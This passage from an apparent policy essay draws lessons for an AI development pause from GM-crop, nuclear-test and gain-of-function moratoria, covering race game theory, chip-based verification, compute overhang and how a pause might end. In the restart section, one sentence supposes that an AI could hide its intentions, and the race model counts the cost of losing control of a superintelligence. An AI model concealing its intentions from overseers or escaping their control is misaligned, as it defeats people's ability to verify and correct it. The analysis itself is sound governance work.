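CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium* notes that the panel did not decide whether GM products are safe or whether they differ from conventional ones. The panel also declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle, and it recommended no action on the general moratorium because the EU had already resumed approvals. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* concludes that some moratoria on GM crops could still be lawful. That is an advocacy group's reading, but it is consistent with the ruling, since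 the panel faulted only the delay.

Trade law could apply to some kinds of AI halt. A government that only forbids training above a given size on its own territory does not keep out foreign products, so exporters would have little basis for a complaint. If it also banned the sale of foreign models, or left their applications unanswered, while domestic models stayed on the market, the case would be more like the European one. The relevant treaties would probably be those on services and technical standards, which have exceptions for national security. A complaint would also take a long time to resolve. The GM panel reported more than two years after the halt had ended, and since December 2019 the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can stall the outcome by appealing.

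### Effects that outlasted the halt

European research on GM crops shrank while approvals were suspended. In 2003 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that notifications of field trials had fallen by 76% since 1998, and that 61% of the companies it surveyed had cancelled GM research projects. Over the same years American farmers adopted the technology widely, and by 2005 GM varieties made up 85% of US soybeans and 76% of US cotton, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

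The EU never caught up in growing GM crops. In 2023, its farmers grew only one, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, on roughly 50,000 hectares, almost all in Spain. GM crops covered over 200 million hectares worldwide that year. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. The EU did resume approvals, and had authorised 34 GM organisms since 2003 when WTO (2010) was published, but nearly all were for import.

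The halt was not the only cause of this. Supermarkets had begun removing GM ingredients before June 1999, activists tore up field trials, and since 2015 EU law has let each country ban cultivation for reasons unrelated to safety. More than half did so within months. The public hostility that led to the halt would have hurt the industry anyway. Still, six years without approvals gave companies a good reason to leave, and they did not return when the halt ended.

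The moratorium may also have had effects outside Europe. American lawyers told the WTO panel that it had led some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and impede research. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports this argument without endorsing it.

The EU is loosening its rules for gene-edited crops. In 2018 its Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the 2001 directive, even when breeders add no foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to treat gene-edited plants much like ordinary crops if they have a limited number of edits of a kind that conventional breeding could also produce. More heavily altered plants would stay under the GM rules. The agreed law applies only after two years' notice, so the older rules still govern gene-edited plants in 2026, more than two decades after the halt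 ended.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The nuclear powers stopped testing through separate pledges. The Soviet Union announced a suspension in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, while the United States and Britain were about to start theirs. In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn, set off two more explosions in the first days of November, and then stopped too.

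No treaty bound the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union to stop testing. Eisenhower let the American pledge lapse at the end of 1959 and promised only to give notice before resuming tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his country would not test unless the West did. For the next twenty months, the halt depended on each side expecting the other not to test.

Governments could partly verify the pledges from a distance. Explosions in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris and pressure waves that foreign instruments can detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs agreed that about 180 monitoring posts could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests soon proved harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and an American physicist calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavern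 would shake the ground hundreds of times less. The Geneva talks stalled over how many inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Weapons research also continued within the terms of the pledges. At Los Alamos, American scientists ran dozens of experiments with fission yields too small to detect from abroad.

France had made no pledge to stop testing, and it exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960. The Soviet government protested but kept its own pledge. At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, it announced that it would resume testing, and it later cited the French tests among its reasons. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and more than 50 others by early November, including the largest ever, at about 50 megatons. A series that size takes months to prepare, and Western governments had not expected it. The United States resumed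 underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' violations without inspectors. The treaty allowed underground tests. The Soviet Union would accept at most three inspections a year to verify a ban on those, and the United States wanted seven.

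### Does a pause hand the lead to rivals?

In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made the usual objection to a moratorium on AI, that the country would lose its competitive edge over China. Qi (2026) reported the remark in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* for the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*.

The EU halted GM crops alone, and its industry fell behind and stayed behind. Losing that lead did not endanger Europe, because its farmers went on buying American soya and GM crops cannot be used to threaten a country. The nuclear case is closer to AI in this respect, and more encouraging. For almost three years, two hostile powers refrained from testing weapons that both thought vital to their survival. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it gained a lead of several months but no decisive advantage, because each side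 already had enough bombs to deter the other. A lead of a few months might matter far more in AI if systems have begun to improve their successors.

The Chinese government has so far treated American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind. Amodei's September essay asked for both global pacing and tighter controls on chip sales to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A foreign ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering" and said that all parties should work together. In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Her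 question is fair, and chip controls do make a deal harder for Beijing to accept. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one.

Game theory gives a more exact account of when a pause would suit both sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt. The model has five variables:

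- *C* is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, where winning safely is worth 1. Both states suffer it, whoever caused it.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything).
- *s* is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.
- Δ is the leading state's head start in capability.
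- σ is the uncertainty of the race. The larger it is, the less a head start decides who wins.

Let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. For the leader that is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the follower has the remainder. Let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost that a state gets by racing against one that pauses. If the rival pauses, pausing serves a state's interest when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

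If the rival races, the condition is stricter:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the states are level, so that *P* = 0.5, and that *W* = 1, *s* = 0.85 and σ = 0.1. Then *B* = 1.5. Pausing pays above a *C* of about 1.6 if the rival pauses, but only above about 8.9 if the rival races. With *C* set at 3, a state can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
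|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| State races | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each state does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing. Johnson's objection is therefore correct only about a lone pause. Whether the states pause or race depends on whether each can trust or check the other.

If one side has a head start of Δ = 0.1, it wins 73% of the time when both choose the same policy. The leader would join a mutual pause if *C* exceeded about 0.4, but the follower would join only if *C* exceeded about 2.8, because it gains more by racing while the leader waits. In this model, chip controls that widen the American lead make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

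The weakest assumption is that a pause removes the danger entirely and that someone still builds a safe superintelligence afterwards. A pause that only postponed the risk would be worth much less. Each government acts on its own estimate of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, but they rely mostly on Western polls, expert statements and new safety institutes, which are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe.

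### Checking a halt in AI

The most detailed plan for verifying a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit training runs by their total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Some models that already existed in 2025 were trained with more than the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

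The coalition would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and officials would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facility to check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

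The 16-chip limit leaves little room to cheat. If each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, a hidden set of 16 would pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the prohibition threshold. To reach it sooner, a cheater would have to link many such sets, which is harder to hide.

Nuclear tests were easier to check in one respect, because a monitoring post can record an explosion from another continent. A data centre training a banned model uses electricity and gives off heat much like one serving customers, so inspectors have to go inside. Washington and Moscow could not agree on a number of inspections between three and seven a year, and this AI treaty would station foreign inspectors permanently at the most valuable computing sites in both countries. But the chips are specialised and expensive, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Counting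 them is more like accounting for enriched uranium, which international inspectors have done for decades, than like detecting explosions.

Better algorithms are the harder problem, because they let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Models trained with 10^24 FLOP will become more capable every year, whereas a five-kiloton explosion stays the same size. The draft therefore also restricts research and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, but a new algorithm leaves much less evidence than a data centre.

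The Soviet preparations of 1961 are a further warning for an AI pause, during which computing power would accumulate unused and could permit a sudden jump when training resumes. A treaty that monitored only training runs would not detect this compute overhang. Tracking chips would at least show each side how large a jump the other could make.

Governments have often declared restraint without providing any way to check it. In 2010 the parties to the UN biodiversity convention invited governments to hold off on climate geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), except for small studies, until there was enough science to justify it. The decision is not binding and set up no inspections. In 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, asked states to halt work on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, but his call also came with no verification system.

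The United States and China are still at this stage on AI. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, with a dialogue to follow in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). According to the US treasury secretary, Trump and Xi agreed in November that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The US government had tightened its chip restrictions that week. Neither side has explained how the military pledge will work, according to Udinmwen (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

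## The US pause on gain-of-function research funding and what followed

The American halt on gain-of-function research began with scientists who agreed to stop, as the halt on recombinant DNA research had. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers often use as a model for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. A US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave some details out of the teams' papers. In March 2012 the board voted to support full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

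### The influenza moratorium of 2012

On 20 January 2012, during that argument, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals. According to *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013), they wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, describe their safety measures, and let governments review their policies.

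The moratorium was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists ended it because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States, which had paid for much of the research, was still writing its rules. Fouchier did not want to wait for them, and asked "So, how long do you want us to wait?" in WFDD's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research*.

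Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the decision to end the moratorium "premature and irresponsible" in CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), because nobody independent had weighed the risks against the benefits. He had a point, since the scientists who wanted to resume also judged whether the conditions for resuming had been met. Fouchier expected to restart within weeks on the part of his work that NIH did not fund. Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules, so the funder could still hold him back after the scientists' own pledge ended.

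Under those rules, issued in February 2013, officials at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, would review proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. They could approve a proposal only if the resulting virus could also evolve naturally. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. It rules out creating a pathogen that would threaten people only if it escaped from the project that made it.

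### The funding pause of 2014–17

In 2014, US government laboratories shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened in laboratories that should have been among the most careful in the country.

On 17 October the White House stopped funding projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy. The head of an agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

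NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts it thought the pause affected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). NIH later counted 21 projects that the pause had stopped, and it allowed ten of them to continue.

The government enforced the pause by withholding its own funding, so it could not compel anyone who did not take federal money. According to one 2023 estimate, private organisations carry out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Research on pathogens the pause did not cover could also continue.

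NIH decided that a grant for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the pause. To decide this, officials had to predict the result of an experiment that nobody had done. The researchers had to stop and report to NIH if a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. Since the Covid-19 pandemic, critics have argued that the pause should have covered this work. NIH says that the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus, but that does not settle whether officials applied the pause correctly.

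The government used its pause better than the influenza scientists had used theirs. The National Academies held two international meetings, and NIH commissioned an ethical analysis, *Gain-of-Function Research*. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, delivered a study of risks and benefits in April 2016. A month later the biosecurity board reported that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It proposed to define that subset as projects that would create a pathogen likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious disease or death, whatever the starting organism.

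Gathering the evidence took 19 months, and turning it into a working rule took another 19. The White House published guidance in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own review system that December. The pause then ended for that department alone. No other department set up a review system, so, as Epstein points out, they remained under the pause.

### Four reviews in seven years

The health department reviewed four projects under the 2017 system. It approved two that the pause had frozen, after changes to reduce their risks. It funded only the less dangerous parts of a third and rejected the fourth, submitted in 2024.

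That number surprised people who had helped write the policy. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, the official term for the pathogens the system covered. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the term or most such research escaped review, and finds neither explanation reassuring.

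Auditors found problems that would let such work escape review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funding officials had to decide for themselves. The same month, the department's inspector general found that NIH had not effectively monitored the grants that included the Wuhan work. One progress report arrived nearly two years late. Outsiders could not easily check the reviews, because the department did not publish its assessments or say how many proposals researchers had withdrawn.

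### New rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In May 2024, the Biden administration announced broader rules that covered pathogens that cause only moderate disease, and experiments that help a pathogen get past existing immunity. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the rules an A minus in Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would still learn little about risky projects. The rules were narrower than a proposal from the previous year, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). They also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, which Epstein considers a serious omission.

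The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took 441 days. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss its deadline.

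The new policy issued by the United States Government (2026) on 20 July turned part of the halt into a standing ban on federal funding. The ban covers research that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment, and the revival of an extinct pathogen. Research that only might lead to one of these outcomes can go ahead once an independent panel confirms that it falls outside the ban. Researchers must state in writing whether their work is covered, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for five years.

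Officials changed the definition at nearly every step:

| Rule | Organisms | What brings research under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium, 2012 | H5N1 bird flu | It leads to viruses that spread more easily among mammals |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Officials can reasonably anticipate more harm or more airborne spread in mammals |
| Review system, 2017 | Any pathogen | The enhanced result would probably spread widely and cause serious disease in people; surveillance and vaccine production are exempt |
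| Strictest category, 2024 | Any pathogen | The enhanced result could cause a pandemic of at least moderate disease and pose a significant threat |
| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | It seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, with significant consequences for society |
| Funding ban, 2026 | Any biological agent, including "mirror" organisms built from reversed molecules | As in 2025, or it runs a substantial risk of such an outcome |

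The seven outcomes in the table closely match a list in a 2012 policy on research that others could misuse, but that policy covered only 15 pathogens and toxins. The 2026 ban has no list of organisms, so a scientist can no longer look up a name to find out whether it applies.

Researchers complain that these halts stop useful work. The 2014 pause interrupted attempts to develop a mouse model of MERS, which scientists wanted for testing vaccines and drugs. The 2025 halt stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The halt also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function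 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, but the policy says it permits the development of essential medical products. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspended projects would stay paused until agencies issued guidance and set up the panel, with deadlines in October and November.

Critics complain that dangerous work gets through, and they have the better case for the years from 2017 to 2024. Four reviews in seven years is very few, even if many of the survey's respondents misread the question. Since 2025 the researchers have had the stronger complaint, because it is hard to see why a halt aimed at pandemics included so much tuberculosis research. Lipsitch said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the 2026 policy could still turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive".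 The ban still doesn't cover privately funded research, although institutions that take federal money must now report such work to the government.

### Deciding which AI training to stop

An AI pause would need a similar definition, and a case from biology shows why it matters. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, left viruses that infect people out of its training data to make the model harder to misuse. Other researchers then trained it further on 110 such viruses. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the model acquired a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. That ability could be used to update a vaccine or to make a virus more dangerous.

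A rule based on expected results would probably cover this experiment, because the researchers were testing whether the missing ability would come back. But a vaccine company could do the same training and expect only a better vaccine. The 2017 rules exempted laboratory work to develop vaccines. The 2026 policy does not prohibit either project, because it does not restrict purely computational research unless certain foreign countries or institutions are involved.

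A rule based on computing power would be clear but not very sensible here. The extra training took a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training, far below the 10^22 operations at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would begin monitoring. If regulators also counted the original training, about 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would exceed the treaty's limit, but so would the total for adapting Evo 2 to breed better wheat.

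Measuring what the model can do comes closest to measuring the danger, but the result depends on the test. Chan and colleagues describe a written test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the best model scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Yet in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. A regulator relying on the written test would therefore have had more reason to worry than one relying on the trial.

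Developers also can't run a capability test until they have a model to test. Epstein makes the same point about pathogens, arguing that it makes no sense to finish an experiment to learn whether anyone should have done it. Developers can test a model at intervals during training, but this helps less with sudden improvements than with gradual ones.

Computing power therefore seems to be the best basis for deciding who must submit to testing, since inspectors can estimate it before a training run begins. Regulators should then use the test results to decide whether training continues. This approach would still miss the Evo 2 experiment unless regulators also monitored how people used released models.

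### Compute overhang and the restart

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum published a series of essays called the AI Pause Debate. One of the main objections to a pause was that it would create a compute overhang, meaning that available computing power would keep growing during the pause and AI capabilities would jump when training resumed. Better algorithms would add to the jump.

Suppose, for illustration, that each year the computing power available for the largest training run doubles and better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result. Effective computing power then grows fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, a company could train, in a single run, a model with 4 × 4 = 16 times the effective computing power of the last one. Without the pause, developers would have reached that level over two years and several models, with a chance to notice problems along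 the way.

If an agreement froze the supply of chips as well as limiting training, only algorithms would keep improving, and the jump would fall from a factor of 16 to a factor of 4. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, thinks the specialised supply chain for chips gives governments real leverage, but expects algorithms to be harder to restrain. A long pause might also reduce investment in chips, though companies would still buy them to serve existing models to customers.

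Governments could also restart training gradually. In the example, algorithms have become four times as efficient, so the first new run would use a quarter of the operations allowed before the pause and produce a model about as capable as the old ones. If officials then doubled the permitted effective computing power every three months, the limit would rise 16-fold a year and catch up with the technology after two years. Progress would still be twice as fast as before the pause, when doubling took six months. Officials would also need the power to hold back companies with idle chips, much the same power they needed to impose the pause.

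Another contributor to the debate worried, conversely, that a temporary pause might never end. If an AI can hide its intentions, nobody can prove that it is safe, and governments afraid of a sudden jump in AI capability may keep extending the halt. Germany's three-month moratorium on its older nuclear reactors in 2011 became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. The American research halts also give this worry some support. One never ended for most departments, and the other far outlasted its planned 120 days because officials had not written the rules that would end it. A fixed waiting period like Anthropic's 14 days avoids this problem, but it ends even if nobody has learned anything.

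Carlsmith adds a difficulty that the biologists did not face. Rival states would have to approve each new step together, and they would find it hard to evaluate one another's models without sharing algorithms that each wants to keep secret.

The most specific proposal for ending an AI agreement comes from Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what achievement would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. The paper considers a limit on training compute, with NATO countries and China as members, and recommends the following terms:

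- The limit applies for five years. During that time a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it, which must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption.
- The member states have to agree to the conditions. If they cannot do so within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
- A country may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. This is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

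Once the members agree that a condition has been met, they would raise the limit in stages. Finke prefers a limit on computing power for now, because nobody has a definition of dangerous capability that developers could not get around.

Leaving the conditions until later is reasonable, since experts do not agree on what would make further development safe. The risk is that the limit will lapse if they still disagree after five years. The American funding pause continued until officials adopted a policy, so delay prolonged it. Under Finke's plan, an extension requires agreement, so a government that wanted the limit to end could refuse. If chips kept doubling in power every year, as in the example above, that government could start a training run 32 times larger than the old limit on the day the agreement lapsed. Keeping the limit in place until the members agreed on conditions would remove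 the incentive to refuse, but it would also make governments more reluctant to sign.
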